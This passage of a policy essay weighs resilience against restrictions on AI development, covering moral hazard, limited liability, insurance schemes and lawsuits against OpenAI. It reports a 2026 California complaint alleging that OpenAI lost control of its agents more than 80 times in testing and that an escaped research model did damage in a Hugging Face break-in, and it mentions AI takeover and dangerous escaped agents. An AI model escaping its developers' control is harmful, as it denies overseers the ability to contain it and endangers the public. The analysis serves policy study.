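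OpenAI's leaders have also linked resilience to wide release. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that spreading power widely would let more of the world help build a "resilience ecosystem". The ecosystem would include ways to recover quickly from disruptions that AI causes. They compared it to the safer roads, seat belts and traffic laws that let people keep driving.

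Here an AI developer is clearly treating society's ability to recover as a reason for wide use of AI. But recovering from disruptions is much easier than recovering from an AI takeover. The history of road safety partly supports the comparison with roads, because deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing. But governments also imposed speed limits, driving tests and compulsory insurance, so an AI policy modelled on road safety would restrict developers as well as protect everyone else.

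### Resilience instead of restrictions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They advise governments to make resilience their central strategy and to reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open models. They argue that the necessary knowledge has already spread too far for such limits to work, and that enforcement would become more intrusive as training costs fell. They add that if everyone relied on a few approved models, a single flaw could expose them all.

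Narayanan and Kapoor would replace some limits on AI with resilience, but their argument doesn't depend on people recovering from a catastrophe. They mainly expect a catastrophe to be unlikely. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss, and expect companies to catch a badly behaved system in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. Some of their objections to nonproliferation don't apply to pacing, which could slow every developer without leaving the technology in fewer hands.

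They accept that some of their advice could backfire if they are wrong about AI. Promoting open models would help many people defend themselves, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend promoting these models cautiously and being ready to change course.

In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan present the lack of costs to AI companies as an advantage of resilience. They point out that computer users survived the first internet worms without governments restricting access to computers. Instead, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their products automatically and distributed fixes faster. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to the newest models may help in the short run, but estimate that openly available models are only months behind.

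Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the American government has done little to build resilience, which requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. This is dangerous even if resilience never leads developers to take more risk, because a government could reject restrictions on the grounds that resilience is better and then fail to build it.

### Resilience as a way to win

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by RAND in July, Jackson (2026) makes a case for resilience that might appeal to governments more interested in winning than in safety. Jackson assumes that damaging AI accidents will become a normal part of life. The country that gains most from AI would then be the one with the most benefit left after subtracting its losses from accidents, and that might not be the country that develops the technology first.

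In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up's accident costs are only 5 percent lower than the leader's. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to each country and accidents cost the leader 95, leaving it 5. The runner-up starts three years later, but its accidents cost 90.25, so it gains 9.75 a year and overtakes the leader about six years after the leader started. If the leader's accidents cost only 20, the runner-up would gain 81 a year to the leader's 80 and would not catch up until 243 years after the leader started. A small advantage in resilience therefore lets the runner-up catch up quickly only if accidents destroy most of what AI is worth.

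Jackson sets aside national and global catastrophes and says the paper is not an argument against prevention, but also writes that resilience measures would "support national racing to increasingly advanced AI capability" because they hedge against the risks. RAND similarly argued in its 1958 study that civil defence would give the United States more freedom of action. A government could agree with Jackson about prevention and still treat resilience as a reason to develop AI faster.

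Resilience could also make a race less dangerous, because a country that expects to catch up later loses less by coming second. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, recovery that cut the harm of a disaster from 100 to 80 raised the chance of one from 37.5 to 50 percent. But if resilience also cuts the harm of losing the race from 40 to 30, the chance of disaster falls to 33 percent. The effect on a race therefore depends on which of the two harms resilience reduces by the larger proportion.

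### What governments have said

Few national strategies seem to follow Jackson's reasoning so far. Jackson finds that the American AI Action Plan of 2025 ties national advantage to developing and deploying AI quickly. China's latest five-year plan calls for managing the risks of AI systems throughout their lives, and its AI+ policy calls for early warning and emergency response. The European Union's AI Act puts much more emphasis on safety. In Jackson's reading, none of them treats the ability to absorb AI failures as a source of national advantage. This is some evidence that expected recovery does not yet drive national strategy, but published plans are a small part of what officials say and do.

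Officials who want lighter rules have often given reasons unrelated to recovery. In Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off. The British government argued in its 2023 white paper on AI that burdensome laws could hold back innovation. When the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay some of the AI Act's requirements, it said that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. An official could make any of these arguments without having thought about recovery. The arguments don't show what officials believe privately, or whether better preparations would make them more willing to accept risk.

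### Countries that would recover slowly

Bernardi and colleagues stress that adaptation requires institutions with enough money, technical skill and ability to act. Many poorer countries have less of all three. A country with few electrical engineers may take much longer to restore power after a cyberattack, and a long blackout harms hospitals and water supplies far more than a short one. A new government may also have no contacts at the foreign company whose model its opponents are using against it.

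Rich countries could make this worse by preparing only themselves. Suppose an AI failure would cause 100 units of damage in the developer's country and 100 in a poorer one. Preparations at home reduce the domestic damage to 50, and the developer responds by accepting a 4 percent chance of failure instead of 2 percent. The expected damage at home is still 2, but in the poorer country it doubles from 2 to 4. Jackson notes that countries that use little AI could suffer from other people's accidents without benefiting enough themselves to compensate.

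Regulators could judge a release by the least prepared countries it is likely to reach, or make developers pay for preparations in those countries. An open model could reach every country, so under the first rule its developer could not justify a release by pointing to good preparations at home.

### A company can lose only what it has

Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of harm. That is far above the threshold for a catastrophe in California's AI safety law, SB 53, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Fortune (2026).

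Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, it goes bankrupt, its owners lose $1 trillion, and victims, their insurers and taxpayers bear the other $9 trillion. The victims may not receive even that $1 trillion. Much of an AI company's market value comes from investors' hopes of future profits, which the disaster would destroy, and lenders with a claim on its data centres may be paid before the victims.

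Legal scholars call such a company "judgment-proof" because a court can't make it pay more than it has. This weakens its incentive to be careful. Suppose the chance of the disaster is 1 percent, and that releasing the system earns the company $80 billion, which it pays to shareholders before anything can go wrong. A $20 billion safety measure that halves the chance of disaster would save society $50 billion in expected harm but save the owners only $5 billion, so the company won't buy it.

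Better recovery makes little difference to this company because limited liability has already removed most of the restraint that a belief in recovery could weaken. If resilience reduced the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion, the owners would still lose everything in a disaster, so their financial incentives would stay the same. Those incentives would start to change only once the harm fell below $1 trillion.

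A company that expected the government to rescue it would have even less incentive to avoid risk. If its owners thought the government would save half of their investment, their expected loss from the release would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion. German banks took more risk when they expected a rescue, and an AI company could expect one if hospitals, banks and armed forces came to depend on its systems.

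In November 2025 Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to end up as AI's insurer of last resort. He soon explained that he meant catastrophes such as an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure, and that he did not want the government to write insurance policies for AI companies. The same week David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other companies would replace any that failed.

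Sacks's argument is strongest when customers can switch easily. A government can also protect the public without protecting investors, by keeping a failed company's essential services running and compensating victims while letting shareholders lose everything. Companies would then have less reason to count on a rescue, provided they believed the government would follow this plan in a crisis.

### Insurance and the state as last resort

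Compulsory insurance could make a company pay for the danger of its systems before a disaster, while it still has money. Bernardi and colleagues classify compensation as a remedy because it spreads the cost of an attack. But spreading the cost can make the company less careful unless its premium depends on how dangerous its systems are.

The table shows the company above under several arrangements. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and gains are those of the company's owners.

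| Arrangement | Expected gain without the safety measure | Expected gain with it | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability alone | 70 | 55 | Release without it |
| Owners expect the state to save half of their investment | 75 | 57.5 | Release without it |
| Compulsory private insurance for the first 100 of harm | 69 | 54.5 | Release without it |
| Free state insurance for harm above 1,000 | 70 | 55 | Release without it |
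| Full insurance at a price that matches the risk | −20 | 10 | Release with it |

Free state insurance helps the victims but does not change the company's choice. Full insurance that the company pays for does change it, because the safety measure cuts the premium from $100 billion to $50 billion. If the $80 billion profit is the only benefit of the release, society would also lose $20 billion on average without the measure and gain $10 billion with it.

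No private insurer could sell this policy. In 2025 the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, together had less than $1 trillion of capital. Jackson warns that insurers may also struggle to price AI risks, and recalls fears after the September 2001 attacks that insurers would stop covering terrorism.

The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power since 1957. Nuclear plant operators must buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about costs above that total. Operators pay nothing for this last layer of protection, so it resembles the free state insurance in the table.

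Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that the state insure AI developers against otherwise uninsurable disasters, make the insurance compulsory, and charge each developer according to its risk. Officials would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. The state would collect the fee in advance, so the fee would influence developers even if a disaster left nobody able to pay or receive compensation.

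The fee depends on a probability that nobody knows well. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis and often differ by orders of magnitude. If experts put the chance of this disaster anywhere between 0.1 and 10 percent, the fee could range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. The company would release the system without the safety measure if the fee were $10 billion, as it does under limited liability, and would not release it at all if the fee were $1 trillion. A regulator could still charge more for faults that inspectors can see, such as a test environment with an open internet connection, without claiming to know the exact chance of disaster.

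### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, which under California law is a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

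The California Attorney General argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. On this view, if a hospital buys better defences against escaped AI agents, the developer should pay for them. This conflicts with the idea that resilience should cost AI companies nothing.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it gained unfairly and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about eight minutes. A court could count far more violations,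 such as one for each customer it found OpenAI had misled.

Taking away profits may not achieve much either, because OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage. An order to change OpenAI's testing could matter more, because it would directly lower the chance of another escape, regardless of what the company's executives believed about recovery or how little money it had left after a disaster.

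OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

The case tests whether courts will hold a developer responsible for dangerous conduct while the damage is still small. In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts go further. When an AI system causes a minor harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, he suggested, they should add punitive damages for the larger risk, because nobody could collect them after a catastrophe.

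In the example above, the company ignores $90 billion of expected harm. If the release had a 50 percent chance of causing a minor accident first, damages of $180 billion for that accident would add the missing $90 billion to the company's expected liability. If the chance were only 10 percent, the damages would have to be $900 billion, nearly everything the company is worth. Weil's approach therefore works best for systems that are likely to cause minor accidents before a catastrophe, and can't deter a developer whose system causes none.

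In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, and Altman personally, over harm to ChatGPT's users, seeking damages as well as penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The state's attorney general alleges that they put speed and profit ahead of users' safety. One of the claims is strict liability, which doesn't require proof that a company was careless. An executive who could lose personal wealth may be more cautious than one who risks only the shareholders' money, though no executive could pay for a $10 trillion disaster.

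### Preparing without inviting more risk

Governments could combine resilience measures with a legal cap on AI capabilities. Trammell suggests pairing safety work with such a cap, because a company already at the cap can't offset the safety benefit by building more capable AI.

The government might then raise the ceiling because it feels safer, which would offset some of the benefit, just as if a company had taken the extra risk on its own. Legislators could guard against this by requiring evidence that a disaster has become less likely, not just less damaging, before regulators raise the ceiling.

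Charging developers by risk gives them a reason for restraint, but better recovery can weaken it. Suppose the $1 trillion company pays the full price of its risk and buys the safety measure, and then public spending on resilience reduces the harm from $10 trillion to $3 trillion. The measure now saves the company only $15 billion in premiums and still costs $20 billion, so the company drops it. The chance of disaster rises from 0.5 to 1 percent. Expected harm falls from $50 billion to $30 billion, instead of to $15 billion, so the company's response cancels about 43 percent of the reduction that resilience would have brought.

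If only money were at stake, dropping the safety measure would be sensible, because it now costs more than it saves. But the public paid for the resilience, while the company's total bill fell from $70 billion to $30 billion. Governments could recover some of this money by charging developers for the preparations as well as for the remaining risk. These charges wouldn't help the people who would die in the additional disasters, so a government that wanted to protect them might require the safety measure by law.

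General preparedness is easier to justify because it helps with more than AI disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor call measures such as early warning systems and more technical expertise in government "no regret" policies. Jackson points out that stronger defences against disease would be useful even if nobody used AI to make a pathogen. Like food reserves for a nuclear winter, such measures keep much of their value even if AI developers respond by taking more risk.

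General measures leave gaps that only AI-specific plans can fill. Jackson notes that emergency officials may have clear authority to cut power to a burning building but not to a data centre that seems to be the source of a dangerous AI agent. Even with that authority, they might have to shut down the whole building, because its operator may be unable to tell which customer's system is causing the trouble. Closing these gaps would improve the chances of recovery, but AI companies would be much more likely to notice these preparations than to notice a grain reserve.

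Trammell's advice can help governments choose among such plans. He recommends making the moderately capable systems that developers would release anyway safer to use, and being more careful about work that mainly makes the most powerful systems safer. Suppose a developer can release a moderate system worth 10 to it, with a 2 percent chance of disaster, or a powerful one worth 30, with a 20 percent chance. In either disaster, the developer and the public would each lose 200. The expected value to the developer is 10 − 4 = 6 for the moderate system and 30 − 40 = −10 for the powerful one, so it releases the moderate one.

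If the government halves the damage that only the moderate system could do, the developer's choice stays the same, and the public's expected loss falls from 4 to 2. If it halves the damage from both systems, the powerful one becomes worth 30 − 20 = 10 to the developer, compared with 8 for the moderate one. The developer switches to the powerful system, and the public's expected loss rises to 20. By this reasoning, manual controls for power grids that already use AI are a safer investment than a plan for defeating a superintelligence that developers are still afraid to build. But that plan might matter most if a less fearful developer built the superintelligence anyway.

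Trammell also favours work in areas where people are slow to respond to added safety, and measures whose effectiveness developers underestimate. He doubts that safety research could stay secret, because developers have to know about a technique to use it. Many recovery measures, such as stored food, can work without developers knowing about them. A democratic government can't hide large preparations and shouldn't mislead the public about them, but it can avoid overselling them and publish failed test results. An executive who reads that an emergency shutdown took nine hours instead of one has less reason to count on it.
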